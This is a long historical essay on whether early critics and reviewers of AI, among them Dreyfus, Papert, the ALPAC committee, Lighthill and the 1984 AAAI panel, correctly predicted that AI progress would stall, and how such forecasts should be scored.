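| I. Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word dictionaries | Programmable | Programs did this by 1965 |
| II. Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Out of reach of digital computers | Neural networks on digital chips translate, converse and recognise faces |
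| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers, simple logic, reading a typed page | Programmable | In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematical proofs | Possible only to a small extent | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016, and have proved important new theorems |

Dreyfus was right about the two easy areas and wrong about the two hard ones, although it took about half a century to prove him wrong about the second hard area. He did think computers could be useful as assistants in the hard areas. He wrote that a chess player who focused on the interesting part of the board and left the counting to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". Grandmasters began to play public games with computer help in 1998, and for some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer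 alone.

### Papert's reply

Papert replied to Dreyfus in a draft memo for MIT's AI group in January 1968. He had a stake in the argument because he worked on the kind of project that Dreyfus ridiculed. Papert objected to people praising weak arguments because they liked the conclusion, and said he did not care whether Dreyfus believed that machines would play chess. He found three claims in Dreyfus's work: that digital computers are limited in principle, that AI was stagnating, and that the limit lay not far beyond what programs had already achieved. He thought the stagnation claim mattered most because Dreyfus used it to support dividing intelligence into areas that computers could and could not handle.

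Papert first objected that Dreyfus had relied mostly on early work collected in anthologies, which might by itself explain why he saw early success and then no progress. Dreyfus's bibliography largely supports this. Ten of its 43 items are chapters from a single 1963 anthology, and the few items from 1964 are mostly surveys and general discussions. Dreyfus left out, among other work, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English and one by Thomas Evans that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Both men had done this work at MIT by 1964, so Dreyfus had little excuse for missing it.

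Dreyfus also never said how he measured progress, or how much of it would prove him wrong. He asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a given computer could play. It is fair to criticize any stall forecast on these grounds, but Papert did not do much better. He declared that watching the machines perform was enough to demonstrate "steady progress", and gave no series of results.

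Papert's best objection concerned the size of computers. A program that failed on the small machines of the 1950s might succeed on one with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Dreyfus had mentioned "newer and faster machines" as something for experiment to settle, but did not discuss them further. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone released in 2015, was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which had run one of the early chess programs.

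The twenty in Papert's joke came from checkers. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With about seven legal moves at each turn, there are 7<sup>20</sup>, or roughly 8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible sequences. A computer that examined a million of them a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. Dreyfus may have meant only that a program can sometimes look that far ahead, but as Papert pointed out, this happens only in rare lines of forced moves, which also occur in chess. Chess is a much bigger game, with about 30 legal moves at each turn, but it differs from checkers in degree rather than in kind.

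Papert also thought that Dreyfus, as an amateur, had mistaken a maturing field for a stagnant one. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes. Later, a metallurgist could make a fundamental contribution without being able to do either, and someone who judged progress by counting new aeroplanes would miss it. In a later article, Dreyfus mocked an MIT robot for taking minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and that they had cut the time to a tenth while the article was in press. Dreyfus made a similar mistake about machines for reading print, which he said were still out of sight while the moon project was well under way. The moon project had about 10,000 times the budget, and several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by 1968.

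The problem with this argument is that a defender can describe almost any slowdown as maturity. One way to test it is to check whether the specialised work led to better machines. It quickly did in chess, but for a long time it mostly did not in language and vision. The historian Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s "would not be useful apart from dealing with carefully simplified problems". Bobrow's program, for example, could read English because it treated every story as an algebra problem.

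Some things that Dreyfus thought impossible were already routine. Papert said that Dreyfus's circle of meanings was no worse than a pair of equations such as *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but anyone can work out that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Dreyfus had also predicted that a machine would not be fooled by the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Papert knew of working programs that erred in the same direction as people. But solving two equations is much simpler than understanding a sentence, and Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

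Papert thought that the main obstacles to building a mildly intelligent robot were a lack of money and talented people. He suggested that some ideas might need a hundred years of programmers' work or a memory of a billion bits. Ordinary home computers had that much memory by about 2000 and no such robot had appeared, so a lack of ideas must have mattered more than he supposed. He also dismissed the "romantic" researchers who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves, and called them extremists like Dreyfus. Today's neural networks start with random weights and organise themselves through training, so they are closer to the machines the romantics imagined than to anything Papert was building.

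### The chess match

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The program won easily. SIGART's newsletter printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to Papert, Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus had a point, because the sentence was probably true when he wrote it. But he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near, and had put chess in an area where he expected computers to make little progress. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not a world champion, he could hardly call researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary human ability. If he said yes, his method had led to a wrong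 answer, and nobody could tell where else it would be wrong.

The way Mac Hack played also counted against Dreyfus. It used rules of thumb to pick out plausible moves and searched only those. Dreyfus had objected that any such rules would either discard some good moves or leave too many to search. Mac Hack no doubt discarded some good moves, but Dreyfus also missed good moves when he played.

Still, Mac Hack's victory was a single game against a weak player, and chess has fixed rules and a small board. It had no bearing on whether a computer could follow a conversation or recognise a face, the tasks Dreyfus considered out of reach.

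### How the three claims turned out

Dreyfus's claim that digital computers were limited in principle has proved wrong for the activities he named. Digital computers now translate, recognise faces and answer riddles. In Dreyfus's defence, Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on symbols and explicit rules. Parts of the paper support this reading, but Dreyfus also wrote that machines able to handle the non-formal area "could not be digital computers", and he ended by looking forward to "non-digital automata". He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but thought that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long.

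Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that a digital computer might learn the abilities he described by training on examples, without simulating a brain in detail. He came close to this idea when he wrote that the only way to make a computer translate was "to program it to learn about the world". But he then dismissed learning as a solution, because learning a language seemed to require the same human abilities that programs lacked.

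His account of those abilities has held up better than his forecast. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, used one neural network to suggest promising moves, another to judge positions, and a search to work through the consequences. The networks' role resembles zeroing in and the search resembles counting out, but a digital computer did both.

Dreyfus was right in 1965 that some areas of AI were stagnating, but he generalised from a few well-known projects to the whole field. He was right about translation, which the American government stopped funding a year later, and right that GPS had run into trouble. He was wrong about chess and print readers, and new work was appearing elsewhere, including Bobrow's and Evans's programs.

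Dreyfus's claim that the boundary was near is the hardest to score because he never gave a date. He also became more confident as he went along, writing that the boundary "may be near" on page 64 and "is near" by page 84, although most of the pages between are philosophical argument with little new evidence about programs. Chess programs met no boundary short of the world championship. In language and vision, programs built on hand-written rules improved slowly but never came close to ordinary human ability, so a reader who thought he meant those programs could say he was right. But he wrote about digital computers, and his claim about them was wrong. The funding cuts at the leading laboratories around 1974 don't support him much either, because he was forecasting the limits of the technology rather than its funding.

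### Taube and Searle

Dreyfus and Mortimer Taube, a librarian who had attacked machine translation in 1961, both expected translation to fail, but only Dreyfus gave reasons that a programmer could have used. Dreyfus at least tried to explain what intuition does and why programs lacked it, while Taube mostly assumed that computers could not have any. Taube relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading Taube after four chapters, objects that the theorem has not prevented human brains from being intelligent, and that Taube never explains why it should prevent machines from being so. Taube also seems to argue that machines cannot learn, but then admits that some programs had learned to play checkers.

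The philosopher John Searle published a more famous argument in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. People outside would think the room understood Chinese, but he would understand nothing, and Searle concluded that a computer following a program would not understand anything. His argument did not predict that AI would stall. He allowed that a machine might behave exactly like a person and still lack understanding, so no achievement by a machine could prove him wrong.

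Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless derive some predictions from the intuitions behind Searle's argument. One is that researchers who gave their symbols suggestive names, a habit McDermott had mocked in 1976, were crediting their programs with too much understanding and would not succeed. The decline of rule-based AI after the 1980s fits this prediction, though it doesn't prove Searle's larger point. Another is that a team building AI from brain-like components would do better than one programming an ordinary computer. So far this looks wrong, since neural networks borrow a little from the brain's design but run as programs on digital chips.

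### Could a reader in 1965 have known?

Dreyfus was an outsider in that he had never built an AI system. Armstrong and colleagues call him an "intelligent outsider" and find nothing in his background to suggest familiarity with the field. But he was well placed to follow the research, since he worked at a university with one of the leading AI groups and wrote for an institute that had published six of the Newell and Simon papers he cited. His first brief objections to AI are in the published record of the 1961 discussions at which Shannon and Pierce spoke. He knew what researchers had reported, but most of his technical mistakes came from not knowing how to write a program.

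Although Dreyfus was an outsider, he had a professional reason to hope that AI would fail, much as Simon had one to hope that it would succeed. Dreyfus belonged to the phenomenological tradition, which starts from how people experience the world and has little sympathy for the idea that thinking is calculation. In a 1967 article that Papert quotes, he wrote that highly intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing to phenomenologists and existentialists".

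Later reviewers have judged Dreyfus favourably. Armstrong and colleagues call his insights "astoundingly prescient" for 1965 and say that he was often right for the right reasons, although he pushed his conclusions too far. They give him too much credit on chess when they say he correctly foresaw that decent chess computers were "still a long way off", because Mac Hack was playing respectable tournament chess about two years later. Muehlhauser expected little from a philosopher with Dreyfus's training, but on reading the paper he found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Both judgements date from before computers could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, when Dreyfus's claim about digital computers was easier to excuse.

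The two disagree more about what someone should have thought at the time. Armstrong and colleagues think a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to doubt Dreyfus, who had no relevant expertise and contradicted people who did. They add that the experts should at least have accepted that he might be right, and watched to see whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found the paper compelling if he had bothered to read it, but admits that the experts' confidence might have put him off.

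In his paper, Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess machines could match the textbooks into the middle game. Papert found that he had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the machines went wrong they would "commit absurdities". Dreyfus also accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of hiding their difficulties in an October 1962 article, although they published a paper calling their program mediocre only four months later. These are good reasons to distrust what he wrote about other people's honesty, but they do not affect the programs' results.

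Readers could also have judged the paper better by taking it one subject at a time. On translation, Bar-Hillel and Oettinger knew the work at first hand and had reached similar conclusions before Dreyfus, so readers had good reason to believe him. On chess, his only evidence was the poor record of a few programs, and none of the programmers he cited thought they had reached a limit. For his claim about digital computers in general, he relied heavily on Shannon, who had said that tasks such as translation "may require a different type of computer". Ten pages after quoting this, Dreyfus wrote that such machines "must be, as Shannon suggests, entirely different from present digital computers".

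## Did government reviewers predict a stall or bring one about?

Unlike Dreyfus, government reviewers had influence over research budgets. In the United States, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported on machine translation in 1966. In Britain, Sir James Lighthill's report on AI as a whole came out in 1973. Both reviews were mostly right about what computers would be able to do ten years later, but funders made cuts after each one, so the reviewers may have helped bring about some of what they predicted.

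### The translation committee

In October 1963, after funding machine translation research for about ten years, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up a committee, ALPAC, which published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

The chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. Five other members stayed to the end. Anthony Oettinger at Harvard and David Hays at the RAND Corporation had led research on machine translation. Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, a computer scientist, had helped design the programming language ALGOL. John Carroll was a psychologist who studied language, and Eric Hamp was a linguist. Half the members had therefore worked on translation or computing, so the committee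 was closer to a group of adjacent experts than to a group of outsiders.

The reviewers began with practical questions that few translation researchers had asked. The US Air Force ran a service in Ohio where editors corrected a computer's rough translations from Russian. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the same office's human translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency using freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. An English translation usually has more words than its Russian original, so the real gap was smaller than it looks. But the Air Force's figure left out overheads and equipment costs. Its service took 109 days on average, while the agency promised 50 pages in 15 days.

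The machine translations were also poor. In one set of tests, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Even with editing, comprehension was 13 per cent lower. ALPAC printed four systems' translations of a Russian article about space biology, one of which rendered the Russian name for guinea pigs literally as "maritime piglets". The committee noted that sentences from a 1954 demonstration were more readable because the text had been simple or specially selected.

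Finally, the committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and closely related research. The members could not see why it should spend so much to mechanise a small and badly paid trade.

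The committee's forecast was much shorter than its assessment of the present. It defined machine translation as useful translation without human editing, and it saw none "in immediate prospect" for general scientific text. The members thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out. They also quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but said nobody could guess when.

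The committee's forecast still held ten years later. In 1976 no system could produce reliable translations of general scientific text without an editor. A Canadian system called Météo started translating weather forecasts the following year, but these have a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns. Machines now translate general text well enough for most purposes, so Yngve was right too. The committee had not looked that far ahead, so progress made half a century later should not count against its forecast.

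### What ALPAC asked for and what followed

ALPAC recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and practical help for human translators. The members wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science whether or not it improved translation. The practical help had already been tried. In a German military trial, translators without a computer-made glossary took 66 per cent longer on average than those with one. At the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, a computer searched for earlier sentences that resembled the one a translator was working on. Professional translators now routinely use software that does much the same, so this was probably the committee's best piece of foresight.

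Pierce later estimated that computational linguistics needed $2.5 million to $3 million a year. Government spending on machine translation and related work had averaged about $2 million a year, so following his advice would have increased spending. Hays, who worked in the field the committee wanted to support, would also have benefited.

Pierce made the estimate because people at the academy feared that the report, read by itself, would end support for computational linguistics as well. Their fear was reasonable because most of the funded research on language processing was then devoted to full-scale machine translation (Hutchins 1996), so a cut to translation funding would affect nearly everyone in the field. By the time Nelson (1967) reported on this in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had translation projects, among them Georgetown University and the University of Texas.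 Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, a history on a translation company's website, also lists Wayne State University among the places where research continued.

The cuts probably made little difference to whether the ten-year forecast came true. Groups in Canada, Europe and the Soviet Union carried on, and none had solved the problem by 1976 either. It is harder to say whether steady American funding would have brought good translation forward from, say, the 2010s to the 1990s. The statistical methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and machine-readable text than anyone had in 1966, which suggests the delay was modest.

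### Why Britain asked an applied mathematician

Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, commissioned Lighthill to review AI because the council was receiving more and more requests for money. Edinburgh's researchers also wanted a PDP-10, the American computer that most US AI laboratories used. Flowers wanted someone outside the field with experience of research combining mathematics, engineering and biology. Lighthill held a chair in applied mathematics at Cambridge, had founded the study of aerodynamic noise, had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment and had recently become interested in biology.

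Lighthill was an outsider to AI, but he was not entirely independent. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried about costs and gave him a fairly strong indication of what it expected him to find. That account relies on archival work in Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. In the early 1950s, he delayed an important paper for sixteen months while he rewrote it so that engine designers could follow it. Anyone who knew this about him could have guessed that he would be critical of programs that stacked simulated blocks.

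Lighthill spent 39 working days on the review and charged £12.60 a day. He described it as a lay person's highly personal view. The council published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered programs with a practical use, such as reading print, recognising speech or working out the structure of chemicals. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, which used programs to test theories about the brain and the mind. B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" that this work was supposed to form between A and C. He used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including a program that played chess.

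He thought A and C had produced respectable results, although fewer than their practitioners had hoped. He considered B a failure. Because B was the only link between the other two, he doubted whether AI was a single subject.

His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, which he described in terms of a program's store of knowledge. Suppose a program knows 100 facts and must find the right five to combine to solve a problem. There are about 75 million possible groups of five. If it knows 1,000 facts, there are about 8 trillion, so ten times as much knowledge makes the search about 110,000 times as long. Faster computers help little when the search grows this quickly. He argued that programs succeeded only when their programmers supplied detailed knowledge of the problem to narrow the search, in which case most of the intelligence came from the programmers.

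Lighthill cited DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data, as an example of success through detailed knowledge. He also admired Winograd's SHRDLU, but pointed out that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a table top. He expected combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to a much wider subject. Winograd's later remarks about how fragile the program was suggest that Lighthill judged it well.

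Most of his text is about the past, and many of his facts were hard to dispute. Translation, speech recognition and theorem proving had all disappointed people. Chess programs played like good club amateurs. In 1972 some scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and he reasonably compared their letters with the record of earlier predictions.

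The forecasts take up only a few pages and cover the next 25 years, to about 1997. He expected some work in A and C to progress substantially, especially where researchers knew the practical problem or the biology well. He expected B to keep disappointing people and to lose prestige and eventually funding, and he expected AI to break up as a field. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century.

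### The four replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He said B should stand for basic research, whose purpose was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and he thought finding ways round it was what made the subject interesting. Lighthill had speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth, and Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of his work.

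Sutherland also made something close to a forecast. He wrote that basic AI was advancing rapidly and that progress in handling knowledge seemed to be accelerating. His evidence included new programming languages such as PLANNER and CONNIVER. Neither became a lasting foundation for AI, so his optimism was a less useful guide to the next ten years than Lighthill's doubts. He admitted that he was not an expert in the field. He also thought most British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending a large sum on it at once.

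Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. He thought AI researchers took credit for ideas from elsewhere, and he called "artificial intelligence" a pernicious label for a mixed set of activities. But he warned that it would be disastrous to conclude from this that nobody should support the work. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, in Edinburgh, agreed with much of the report but thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware. He expected the most valuable work to come from programs that expressed theories of thought and perception, and suggested calling the subject "cognitive science". A discipline with that name was well established by the 1980s.

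Donald Michie, the founder of Edinburgh's AI group, had the most to lose. He complained that Lighthill had listed McCarthy, Minsky and other leading Americans as sources after reading their work, without asking for their opinions. He compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight rather than for their own sake. The analogy was good, but Michie gave no date by which his experiments should produce a theory as useful as aerodynamics. Agar found that Michie himself had drawn AI in the 1960s as two large areas joined by a bridge, which looks very like Lighthill's scheme.

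### The debate and McCarthy's review

In June 1973, the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill and three opponents: Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception. The recording is available through AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a University of Edinburgh page. In his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy planned to argue that intellectual mechanisms were worth studying apart from any application and apart from how people or animals think. Lighthill's categories did not include this kind of research.

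The BBC cut one exchange from its broadcast. McCarthy had pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and Lighthill, one of the world's leading experts on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, regretted the cut because the exchange would have shown viewers how quickly Lighthill gave up on a science. Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances. The story comes from an opponent's memory seventeen years later, but if it is accurate, Lighthill's impatience was not a prejudice against AI, since he applied the same standard to his own field.

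McCarthy defended the subject in more detail in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a triumph of conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that these systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would require AI. He also accused Lighthill of treating the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery, although researchers had recognised it from the beginning.

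But his view of the past was surprisingly close to Lighthill's. He called AI research "only moderately successful" and complained that people wrote programs to do something new without explaining how the programs worked. He wrote that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed because the inventors were mistaken about their schemes. The two men disagreed mainly about whether slow progress on a hard problem was a reason to stop.

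McCarthy's forecasts about chess were no better than Lighthill's. He had bet £250 that a program would play much better than a good amateur by 1978, and he lost when David Levy, a Scottish chess master, won a match against the best program of the day. McCarthy also thought master-level play would probably require programs to recognise patterns as people do, but programs reached that level in the early 1980s mainly by searching faster.

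### Scoring Lighthill

The table scores Lighthill's main forecasts after ten years, at the end of the period he chose, and today.

| Forecast | About 1983 | About 1997 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised automation advances, fastest where researchers know the application well | Right; expert systems were in commercial use | Right | Still advancing, but general models now do much of the work |
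| Computer models help psychology and brain science | Right, notably in research on vision | Right | Right |
| General-purpose robots and problem solvers keep disappointing | Right | Right | Wrong for software; general models converse, write programs and prove theorems |
| This general work loses prestige, then money | Right in Britain, mixed in the United States | Mostly right | Wrong; it attracts enormous investment |
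| AI breaks up into separate subjects | Mostly wrong | Partly right; much of the work went by other names | Wrong |

This is a good record up to 1997, and most of the failures in the last column come after the period he was willing to discuss. He also reported that those who had studied the subject generally believed nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge, and nobody did.

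The last column is a fair test of his reasoning, though. Lighthill thought general programs would fail because people would have to supply their knowledge. Today's models get it by training on huge amounts of data, without trying every combination of facts. He considered handwriting completely out of reach, but within his 25 years banks had machines that could read it on cheques. He also wrote that learning programs did not seem applicable to computer chess at the time. In 2017 AlphaZero, starting with only the rules, learned to beat the best conventional chess program by playing against itself. Like Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus, he had found a real obstacle but underestimated learning as a way round it.

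His categories also made it difficult to prove him wrong. He predicted that some robots would become part of A and others part of C, so he could count any success under A or C and leave only failures in B. Jackson's *Reply to Lam* objected that putting expert systems in A meant nobody could use their success to defend mainstream AI, even though the if-then rules they relied on had very mixed origins. In a 1986 interview, Lighthill said that AI had developed very much as he forecast. His forecast would have faced a stricter test if he had named particular projects in 1972 and said which would fail.

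Lam (1990) concluded in *Lighthill 17 years on* that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. Lam, a former civil servant, shared Lighthill's preference for research with a clear use. McCarthy thought this preference had led both men to overlook AI's scientific progress.

### Why the score is suspect

A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause what it predicts. If a reviewer tells a research council that a field will stall, the council may cut its grants, students may choose other subjects, and the field may stall for lack of money and people. If it does, the correct forecast is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the field.

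The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a stall at 80 per cent, when the true chance without a report would be 30 per cent. The expected Brier score is

0.3 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.46,

which is much worse than saying 50 per cent every time. Now suppose that the report leads to cuts, and the cuts raise the chance of a stall to 90 per cent. The expected score becomes

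0.9 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.10.

The reviewer's judgement is just as bad as before, but the forecast now looks excellent.

Lighthill wrote that his forecast would be especially controversial because it was going to a body with substantial influence over AI research in Britain. The computing historians who republished the report say that it caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, described the result as an "AI winter" and blamed Lighthill for a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built useful systems. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because Michie had moved to the sidelines. Both men were defending their own part in the affair, but they agreed that the report had affected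 the course of British AI.

Events in Britain are therefore very weak evidence for his forecast that B would lose prestige and money. Any breakup of the field there is also weak evidence, since he had advised the council that the parts belonged with other subjects.

### The United States as a comparison

Lighthill's report had no direct force in the United States, but he meant his forecast to apply worldwide. He even expected general work to lose its funding eventually in countries where military agencies paid for it. American AI should therefore have fared the same as British AI if he was merely predicting events, and better if he was mostly causing them.

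AI did much better as a community, judging by Nilsson's "boomtimes" and the growth of SIGART. American researchers did not split into separate subjects, and in 1979 they founded a national association for AI. This counts against Lighthill's forecasts about the field's prestige and unity, at least for the first ten years.

Lighthill's forecast about the technology also held in the United States. American laboratories had far more money and better computers, but they did not build a general-purpose robot or problem solver by 1983 either. Much of the field's growth came from expert systems, which depended on detailed knowledge of one subject, as he had said successful programs would. A British report cannot have caused the same technical difficulties in California and Massachusetts.

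The comparison is far from straightforward, however, because ARPA was also making cuts in the early 1970s. McCarthy thought that Congress's demand for direct military uses had pushed American laboratories towards short-range projects, and that one major institution's short-range projects had then "sunk without a trace". General-purpose research may therefore have suffered in both countries, for different reasons. American researchers also knew about the report. According to Agar, Nilsson and ten others wrote to Flowers about it in May 1973, and American officials could have read it too.

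Michie estimated that the American effort was already at least twenty times the size of the British one, and a large field can survive a bad review more easily than a small one that depends on a single council. Growth in membership and funding is also weak evidence of whether the machines were improving. The comparison between the two countries makes it unlikely that Lighthill caused the technical plateau, but it cannot show how much British work he prevented.

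Britain reversed its policy on AI within ten years. In September 1982 the council's successor held a meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and the subject became part of the Alvey Programme, a collaboration between industry and universities. Alvey ran from 1983 to 1990 and cost £350 million, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), although AI was only one part of it. In October 1982 Needham, who had supported Lighthill's conclusions, co-wrote a report recommending a significant upgrade of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

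The reversal shows that the earlier loss of support was not inevitable, but it hardly refutes Lighthill's technical forecast, because knowledge-based systems were close to the specialised work he had favoured. Britain would probably have been better prepared for these systems if it had trained more AI researchers in the 1970s. Sutherland had warned that neglecting basic research would have this kind of effect.

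### What the reviewers knew and missed

ALPAC's great advantage was its data on what a translated page cost, how long it took and how well people understood it. Its members could therefore ask whether machine translation would be useful even if it worked as its builders described, without settling what computers could do in principle. Their independence also helped, but Oettinger and Hays knew the technical difficulties from experience, and a committee without them might have been easier to impress or mislead.

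Lighthill had less of this to offer. He gave no costed recommendations and, as McCarthy complained, cited only a few specific papers, all in passing. But he had no career in AI to protect, which made it easier for him to treat repeated disappointments as evidence. His independence was limited by the council's steer and his own strong views about useful research.

Both reviews were weaker on questions their evidence did not cover. ALPAC measured demand at the prices of 1965. Its members learned that people wanted five times as many free translations as one government programme could supply, but dismissed this, reasoning that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That was sensible advice for a government paying human translators. But once machines made translation almost free, people used it for web pages, messages and menus that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

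## Did the 1984 AAAI panel predict the AI winter?

In August 1984, a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, discussed whether AI was heading for disaster. Unlike Lighthill, who judged AI from outside, the panelists had helped build the field. In the transcript, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, only one of the six speakers clearly expected a bust. The speaker who described the worst case thought it unlikely, and the DARPA official said that government money was safe. Popular histories nevertheless often credit the panel with predicting the winter that began about three years later.

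### Expert systems and the boom

The boom rested on expert systems, whose hand-written rules usually took the form "if these things are true, conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to a particular case. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) gives an example from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antibiotics. The rule suggests the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* if a patient with serious burns has meningitis that may be bacterial and the laboratory saw no organisms in a stained sample.

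MYCIN worked backwards, starting with a possible diagnosis and looking for facts to support it. Other systems, such as R1 (later called XCON), worked forwards from the facts. R1 started with a customer's computer order and worked out which parts it needed and how they fitted together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

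Knowledge engineers wrote the rules, ran the program on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. R1's first version had 480 rules, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, and DEC boasted that R1 and a related program saved more than $40 million a year.

The inference engine contained no medical or engineering knowledge, so a company could sell it empty, as a "shell", and leave customers to supply the rules. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group led the market for shells. Other companies sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Lisp Machines Inc. charged $100,000 for each of its first machines.

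According to figures Phillips collected, expert system sales reached $74 million in 1985. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment that year at around $1 billion. The second figure is much larger mainly because companies were spending heavily on their own AI departments.

Governments were spending on AI too. Japan had started its Fifth Generation project in 1981, hoping to build computers that could hold conversations, translate and reason. DARPA followed in 1983 with Strategic Computing, whose test cases included a self-driving vehicle. Johnson's *Machinery of the Mind* (1984) describes McCarthy at the 1984 conference, squinting at a terminal in a hall where Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were showing their products.

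### What the six speakers expected

Drew McDermott of Yale, who had mocked his colleagues' habits in 1976, opened the discussion. He said that researchers who had been around for more than about four years felt a "deep unease" about high expectations. He asked the audience to imagine that five years later Strategic Computing had collapsed, Japan had given up, every start-up had failed, the big companies had lost interest, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. McDermott, an academic who stood to lose research money in a bust, did not think this "very likely to happen, nor even a milder version of it", but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public to prevent it.

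Roger Schank, also of Yale, worked on programs that understood stories. He was far gloomier. A former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and he had said yes. He explained how it would happen:

1. Large companies such as Xerox, Exxon and Texas Instruments set up AI groups, but there were too few trained researchers to staff them.
2. The groups hired people who had read a book or two, and produced less than the companies expected.
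3. Company presidents complained about the waste to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, above the heads of the people at DARPA.

Schank did not quite say that the government would then cut its funding, but this was clearly his fear. He gave no date.

Schank also worried about a shortage of academic researchers, which could happen even during a boom. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for scientific research than researchers to spend it on, because industry was hiring people to develop products. Schank said that AI would enter its "dark ages" if nobody stayed in universities to do the science.

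Schank's own interests were mixed. He ran a university laboratory, but he had also started a company when the big corporations began to frighten him. His newest firm sold educational software that, he said, contained no AI, so it could have survived a collapse in AI's reputation. He had also been gloomy about the field before the corporate groups became his main complaint. About a year earlier, he had written in *The Current State Of AI* that the field was seriously disrupted because each laboratory trained its own students and pursued its own topics.

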